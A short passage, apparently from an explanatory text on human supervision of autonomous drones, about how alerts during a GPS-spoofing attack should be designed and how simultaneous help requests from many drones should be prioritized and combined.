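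The message should include the live camera image and, if possible, the drone's position from an outside source, since a map based on the spoofed signal would show the same wrong position. A bare warning such as "possible attack, 91% confidence" would be much less useful because it omits what the drone is about to do and how long the supervisor has to stop it.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that when several drones request help at once, the most important requests should come first, and the other drones should choose their own actions as best they can until the operator can review them. A GPS spoofer could easily trigger requests from twenty drones in the same area, and one combined message about the shared problem would take far less of the operator's time than twenty separate ones.
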